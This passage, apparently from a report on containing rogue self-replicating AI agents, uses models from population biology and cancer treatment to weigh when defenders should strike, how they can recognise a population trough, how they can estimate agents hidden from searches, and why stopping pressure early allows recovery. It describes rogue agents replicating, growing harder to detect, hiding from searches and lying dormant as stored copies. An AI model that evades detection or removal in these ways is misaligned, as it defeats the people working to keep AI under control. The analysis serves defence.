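A threshold also makes removing the original type more useful. If adapted agents rely on the rest of the group, as the mutants did in Goldberg and Friedman's model of bacteria, removing any member weakens them.

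The defenders might be able to make the population shrink without removing any agents. If cutting the agents' communication channels split a group of 1,000 into four isolated groups of 250, each group would be below the threshold and would shrink by about 0.9% per interval.

Cancer research shows how much the case for a late strike can depend on a threshold. Patil and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Robert Gatenby's group, in which the second strike was a single cut in the tumour's size. The strike worked well because the group assumed a strong Allee effect, which made even fully resistant cells decline once the tumour was slightly below its usual minimum. Patil and colleagues say that without this assumption, the cut would make almost no difference unless the tumour was already close to dying out by chance.

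Nobody has measured a threshold for AI agents, and agents that replicate independently would not have one. Where a threshold exists, it could change as agents become more capable, so Crawley and Tanaka advise developers to re-estimate it for each new generation of models.

### Recognising the trough

Even if the trough is the best time to strike, the defenders may not be able to tell when it has come, because the population's size changes very slowly near its trough. In the running example, the average curve stays within 13% of its minimum from generation 250 to generation 350. If their counts were off by 10 or 15%, the defenders could not tell where in that period they were. If a generation took 54 minutes, as in Air and colleagues' chain of copies, the whole period would last less than four days.

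If the population is going to die out without further pressure, defenders who wait for a trough before striking will wait until it is extinct, which does no harm in itself. But while numbers are still falling, the defenders do not know whether the population is heading for extinction or for a trough followed by recovery.

Defenders could wait until the population has clearly started to grow again, but the delay would make their strike less effective. Suppose they strike when the average population has grown back to 2,500 agents, 150% above its minimum, around generation 457. Removing 95% of the population would then mean removing 2,375 agents, and would leave a 12% chance of rescue, about twice the chance at the trough.

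Delay did less harm in Dabi and colleagues' simulated tumours. Switching drugs after the tumour had regrown by 10% eradicated it in more than 90% of cases, and waiting until it had regrown by 150% lowered this to about 80%. The second treatment continued after the switch, so its timing mattered less than it would for a one-time treatment. They still argue that waiting for observable relapse may mean switching too late, and that doctors need ways to predict the tumour's minimum from a few scans or tests.

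Defenders' counts can also fall while the number of agents stays the same. Suppose a rogue population stays at 10,000, but its members become 1% harder to detect each generation. If the defenders could see all of them at first, they would count 3,679 at generation 100 and 1,353 at generation 200, as if the population were declining by 1% per generation. Counts would also fall if agents stopped running and left only stored copies, but in that case the number of running agents really would be lower for a time.

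Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two independent searches, and the defenders could try the same with rogue agents. If one search found 400 agents, another found 300, and 60 appeared in both, the second search would have found 15% of the agents seen in the first. If it found the same share of the whole population, there would be about 2,000 agents. But the estimate would be too low if some agents hid well from both searches, and those agents matter most.

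### The danger of easing off

Unlike a single blow, continuous pressure works only while it lasts. The measure that removed a further 1% of all agents reduced the chance of rescue to zero, assuming it never stopped. If the defenders start it at generation 0 and later stop, the chance of rescue depends on how long they kept it going.

| Generations of extra pressure | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
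| 100 | 7.8% |
| 200 | 4.3% |
| 300 | 2.9% |
| 400 | 2.2% |

The first 100 generations of pressure bring more than half of the possible reduction in the probability of rescue, and each further 100 bring less. While the pressure lasts, adapted lineages stay the same size on average, so most die out early by chance. But a few grow by luck, and these can rescue the population once the defenders give up.

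Starting the extra pressure late is worse than stopping it early. If the pressure lasts from generation 300 to generation 600, the chance of rescue is 13%, compared with 2.9% if it is applied only during the first 300 generations. By generation 300, the adapted lineages in populations that will recover are usually large enough to survive a long period without growth. The late campaign requires fewer removals, about 1,750 in the average population that would have recovered, compared with about 5,000 for the early one.

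These figures assume that the original type keeps declining after the extra pressure ends, but the defenders may be causing that decline. In the example where 5% of agents disappear per generation and 4% add a successor, suppose the defenders cause two of the five percentage points of loss. If they stop completely, only 3% of agents disappear while 4% still add a successor, so the original type grows by 1% per generation. The population can then recover without adapting.

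If all pressure ended at generation 300, when the original type still has about 500 members, it would recover 99% of the time even if no adapted type had arisen. This is much higher than the 18% chance of evolutionary rescue. The chance of recovery would be 49% if the pressure ended at generation 500, 9% at generation 700 and 1% at generation 900. Although most of the agents are gone by generation 300, the defenders would have to keep up the original pressure for about three times as long to make recovery unlikely.
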